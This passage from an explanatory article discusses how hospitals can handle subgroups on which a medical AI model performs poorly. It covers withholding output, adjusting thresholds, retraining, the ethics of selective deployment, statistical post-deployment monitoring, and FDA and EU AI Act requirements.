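| Warn users | A membership rule that staff can recognise | Staff attention | Staff forget or ignore the warning |
| Withhold the output and send the case to a person | A membership rule that works before anyone knows the true label | Staff time for every withheld case | The rule misses cases, or people do no better than the model |
| Change the threshold | Scores that still rank cases within the slice, and labelled cases to set the threshold | More false alarms or more misses | The scores contain no information |
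| Collect and label more cases | Access to new cases, and experts to label them | Weeks or months of expert time | Such cases are too rare, or the input doesn't contain the answer |
| Retrain the model | The new labels, access to the model and a complete new test | Development, testing and sometimes a regulator's review | Another slice gets worse |

A hospital can combine these, for example by withholding the output now and collecting cases for retraining in the meantime.

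### Warning users and withholding the output

A warning takes only a message to staff or a line in the instructions. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers list all known limitations of a device, including minor ones such as training data with few examples of a rare form of a disease. Warnings suit a slice where the model is weaker than usual but still useful, because staff can give its output less weight. If the model is no better than chance, staff should give its output no weight, so it's safer not to show it.

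The hospital can withhold the model's output on the slice only if staff or software can tell which cases belong to it without knowing the true label, for example by checking whether a cable crosses either lung.

In the scan-triage example, withholding the output for the 500 scans with cables leaves the model with 9,500 scans. Its accuracy on these is 92.1%, compared with 90% on the full set, only because it no longer handles the scans on which it was guessing. People now have to judge the urgency of the other 5%. If they are right 95% of the time, they will make 25 mistakes on these scans, where the model made 250. Total mistakes fall from 1,000 to 775, so people prevent about one mistake for every two scans they read. If the hospital sent them 500 random scans instead, they would prevent only one mistake for every 20.

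If nobody has time to read the extra scans, the hospital could treat all 500 as urgent. No positive scan in the slice would then have to wait, but 250 negative ones would move ahead of other patients' scans.

These figures assume a perfect membership rule. A detector that finds 80% of the cables and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other scans, like the one in the CAPRA example, would send 875 scans to people instead of 500. The model would still do no better than chance on the 100 scans with cables that the detector missed, and its accuracy on all the scans it handled would be 91.6%. The hospital should also check that people do better than the model on the slice, since some scans are hard for everyone.

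### Changing the threshold

Giving the slice its own threshold can help if the model's scores still separate positives from negatives there. This takes little more than changing a setting, but the hospital needs labelled cases from the slice to choose the threshold and other labelled cases from the slice to test it. Staff also need to know which threshold applies to each case.

If the slice differs from the training data only in how common the disease is, the hospital can correct the model's probabilities directly. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes multiplying the probability of each class by the ratio of its share in the slice to its share in the training data. Suppose a model trained on 50% positives gives a scan a 0.8 probability of disease, and only 10% of scans in the slice are positive.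 The positive class gets 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16 and the negative class gets 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36. After rescaling these to add up to 1, the probability of disease is 0.31.

This correction assumes that positive scans look the same inside the slice as outside it, and that negative scans do too. This assumption would be false if cables hid the disease. The correction also keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't help when the AUROC in the slice is 0.5.

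### Labelling more cases and retraining

A hospital that handles 1,000 scans a week, 5% of them with cables, needs ten weeks to collect 500 scans with cables. Dolin and colleagues suggest getting more from each label by choosing cases on which several models disagree. These cases are useful for training, but the hospital still needs a random sample from the slice to measure accuracy.

Retraining on weak slices has produced only modest gains. In the chest X-ray study, the gain on pacemaker cases was small enough to be due to chance. In *AIA2*, Rao, Han and Huang (2026) tested a method that finds weak slices in text and creates new training examples for them. It groups texts by their embeddings and the model's predictions, then picks out groups whose mix of labels differs from the overall mix. A language model writes new versions of the hardest examples of the under-represented labels, keeping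 each label the same. The method then retrains the classifier and searches again, for eight rounds in total.

The researchers hid several known groups from the method during training, then measured its performance on the worst one. The table compares the method with group DRO, which was used in the pacemaker repair, and two others. Focal loss puts more weight on hard examples, and Just Train Twice puts more weight on examples that a first model got wrong. The first three rows show accuracy and the last two show F1 scores, all in percent.

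| Texts | Focal loss | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | AIA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about disasters | 69.5 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 71.8 |
| Business reviews | 78.4 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 80.9 |
| Hate speech | 54.3 | 52.0 | 54.9 | 57.7 |
| Defence and security documents | 59.1 | 57.8 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
| Specialist texts from five fields | 60.9 | 62.5 | 61.9 | 63.8 |

AIA² beat the best alternative by 0.3 to 1.5 points, far too little to fix a slice at chance. Just Train Twice is meant to help weak groups, but its worst-group score was lower than focal loss's on three of the five datasets, so at least one group in each did worse than under focal loss. Methods that emphasise a model's errors can also do harm if the labels are wrong. AIA² starts from the examples with the highest loss, so it could produce many copies of a labelling mistake.

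A developer who checks only the repaired slice and the average can miss new errors elsewhere. Suppose retraining raises accuracy on the 500 scans with cables from 50% to 80%, which removes 150 errors, but adds 95 among the other scans. Overall accuracy rises to 90.55%. If the 95 new errors all fall within a group of 250 scans, accuracy there drops from 92% to 54%, and the model has a new slice close to chance. The developer therefore has to repeat the whole search on the new version. A model that updates itself continually is even harder to check. Dolin and colleagues warn that such updates can follow random fluctuations and may widen the gaps between groups.

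Retraining may also need a regulator's permission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, manufacturers generally have to file a supplement before changing a device that has full FDA approval. They can avoid this if the change follows a predetermined change control plan and the device remains safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to specify and validate such changes in advance and carry them out exactly as planned. Routine retraining on new data could fit such a plan, but repairing an unforeseen fault might not.

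### The dispute over selective deployment

When a hospital withholds a tool from a slice, some patients get a service that others don't. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) discuss whether this can be fair in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*. A developer whose tool works badly for some patients can delay it until it works for everyone, release it to everyone because it works for most, or release it only to the patients it works for. They call the last option selective deployment and defend it in some circumstances.

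Their easier case is a University of Cambridge model that predicts how women with breast cancer will respond to different treatments. It draws on data from almost a million women. Only about one man has the disease for every 100 women, and hormonal differences make it hard to apply women's data to men. Releasing the model for both sexes could have led to the wrong treatment for men, and delaying it would have hurt women without helping men. Selective deployment, which releases the model only for women, leaves men no worse off than before.

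The harder case is melanoma, a skin cancer that is rarer in people with dark skin but tends to have worse outcomes in them. Google's DermAssist app helps people identify skin conditions from photographs. The published training data for its underlying model contained 46 images of the darkest skin type out of 16,530, and the validation data contained one out of 4,146. Google says it gathered more data before the launch, but there are no public figures on how well the app works in practice. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore ask, as a hypothetical, who should have the app if it helped light-skinned patients and harmed dark-skinned ones.

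One objection to selective deployment is that it first benefits patients who are already better off. Past discrimination may partly explain why the data contain so few dark-skinned patients, so excluding them adds to an existing injustice. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that delaying the app for everyone would help no one and would let some light-skinned patients die. They follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but not infinitely more. In their view, hospitals should give excluded patients priority in other ways, such as easier and cheaper access to specialists. Developers should tell these patients why the tool excludes them and urgently collect the missing data.

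Temporary exclusion could also become permanent. Companies might build a version only for the majority and promise versions for other groups later. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that this is a real risk. They want regulators to check that each exclusion has a good scientific reason and that the company carries out its plan to end it. They also accept that some very small groups may never have a tool that is safe for them.

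Their reply is convincing for a slice at chance, because random output is not a benefit. It is weaker where the model is less accurate but still useful. Vandersluis and Savulescu themselves would then release the tool to everyone, with separate accuracy figures for each group, as long as it did more good than harm for the group with lower accuracy. The reply also depends on excluded patients receiving care at least as good as before. If a hospital installs a triage tool and then cuts its radiologists' hours, patients whose scans the tool can't handle may wait longer than before. The hospital should also check who is in the slice, even if the slice is defined only by equipment. Portable X-ray machines, for example, are often used for the frailest patients.

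Selective deployment is possible only if the hospital can identify the patients to exclude. Vandersluis and Savulescu cite doubts about whether software that detects unfamiliar inputs can identify them reliably. If no method works, they would delay the tool for everyone until it performed reasonably well for the under-represented groups. They also note that the law in many places may discourage developers from excluding people by race, sex or other protected characteristics.

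### Late labels and outcomes that the model changes

New weak slices can appear after deployment, for example when a hospital buys different scanners or changes how it treats a disease. To notice them, the hospital needs correct labels for recent cases, and these often arrive late. A cancer missed at screening may not be found for two years.

Often only some cases get a label. If doctors order biopsies only for the patients a model flags, the hospital can measure how many of the flagged patients have cancer, but not how many cancers the model misses. Sensitivity calculated from the biopsied patients alone would be 100%. The hospital can estimate the number of missed cancers by following up a random sample of the unflagged patients, at some expense. Hospitals can also use substitutes for the true label, such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues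 warn that these substitutes can be noisy and become less reliable over time.

Treatment prompted by the model can also make a correct prediction look like a false alarm, as it can in a trial. If developers retrain on such records, the new model may rate similar patients as low risk, who may then lose the care that was protecting them. Developers can reduce this problem by recording who received the extra care, or by running the model silently for some patients, as some studies do.

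### Comparing cases before and after a date

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor models with formal statistical tests instead of occasional manual checks. They cite a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools. Under their proposal, the hospital samples cases from before and after a given date. It first tests whether the patients, inputs or outcomes have changed. If they have, it tests whether the model's performance has suffered, then looks for the patients most affected.

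For overall performance, the hospital can test whether the score has fallen by more than a tolerable amount or is now below a fixed minimum. But the overall score can stay steady while performance on one slice changes. If accuracy on 500 scans with cables falls from 92% to 50% while accuracy on the other 9,500 rises by 2.2 percentage points, the total number of errors stays almost the same.

To detect such changes, Dolin and colleagues also compare where the model's errors occur. They label each prediction *z* = 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and test whether

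*p*_before(*s*, *c*, *z*) = *p*_after(*s*, *c*, *z*)

where *s* is the model's input and *c* is other information about the patient. If errors have moved from one kind of patient to another, the two distributions differ even when average accuracy is unchanged. They also differ if the hospital simply starts to see more elderly patients and the model is as accurate as ever for each age. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the model has become worse.

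The last step is to search for the group *G* with the largest drop in performance:

maximise *M*_before(*G*) − *M*_after(*G*), with at least *r* cases in *G*

Here *M* is a score such as accuracy. A variant looks for the group in which the joint distribution of inputs and correctness has changed most. The minimum size *r* stops the search from returning a handful of cases that the model happened to get wrong. The largest drop will still be partly due to chance, so the hospital should confirm it on later cases from the same group.

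Dolin and colleagues present this search as an open problem and don't test a method for it. SHIFT, which tests for decay between two settings, comes close to what they describe. Their comparison will miss a slice where the model was at chance both before and after the date, because it only detects change. Finding that fault requires a search before deployment or a test of the slice against a fixed minimum.

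### Why weekly checks need a correction

Testing a slice repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a hospital monitors a slice with 50 labelled scans a week, on which the model is normally right 92% of the time. The table compares two rules for raising an alarm.

| Errors that trigger an alarm | At least one false alarm in a year | Weekly chance of catching a drop to 80% | Weekly chance of catching a drop to 50% |
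|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more out of 50 | 90% | 81% | Over 99% |
| 12 or more out of 50 | 2% | 29% | Over 99% |

Eight or more errors occur in only 4.4% of normal weeks, so the first rule seems reasonable for a single check, but over 52 weeks it will very likely raise a false alarm. The stricter rule prevents most false alarms and still detects a fall to chance in the first week, but it often takes several weeks to detect a smaller drop.

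The hospital can do better with a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 0.80/0.92 = 0.87 for each correct prediction and by 0.20/0.08 = 2.5 for each error. If accuracy is still 92%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the hospital checks it. If accuracy is 80% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 50 scans on average.

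But during good weeks the score shrinks towards zero. If accuracy drops to 80% after ten good weeks, the score will take about nine more weeks to reach 20. A CUSUM chart, a standard tool in factory quality control, solves this by never letting the score fall below its starting value. It reacts faster, but will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes, so its users choose the average time between false alarms.

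A hospital that watches many slices and metrics at once also has to correct for how many it watches. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control what share of alarms are false across an unlimited series of tests.

### What EU and US rules require

Most of the EU AI Act of 2024's requirements for "high-risk" systems do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. For systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules*.

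Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life, without setting a figure. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, override its output and stop it. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data after the system goes on sale.

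Providers must also examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or safety or lead to discrimination. This duty could cover a slice nobody has named, but these articles do not explicitly require providers to search for one. The 2026 amendment may make group audits easier because it extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain biases (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

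In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving their medical devices to the FDA. The agency gives more detailed advice on subgroups and monitoring in its draft guidance of January 2025, which is not binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The guidance was still a draft in early December.

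The draft recommends testing performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site, equipment and other factors that might affect performance. Unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group, that group's sample doesn't have to be large enough to give a statistically reliable result. A manufacturer could therefore follow this advice and still miss a group on which the model does no better than chance.

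The draft also says manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor performance after sale. But the FDA usually doesn't require them to submit one for a 510(k), the route for devices similar to one already on the market. For new types of device and devices that need full approval, the agency may make monitoring a condition.

The FDA warns in the draft that models can learn misleading features of their training data, and that this can affect some patients more than others and be hard to detect. Yet its recommendations on validation, labelling and monitoring do not include searching for weak slices beyond the groups that manufacturers have chosen to test.
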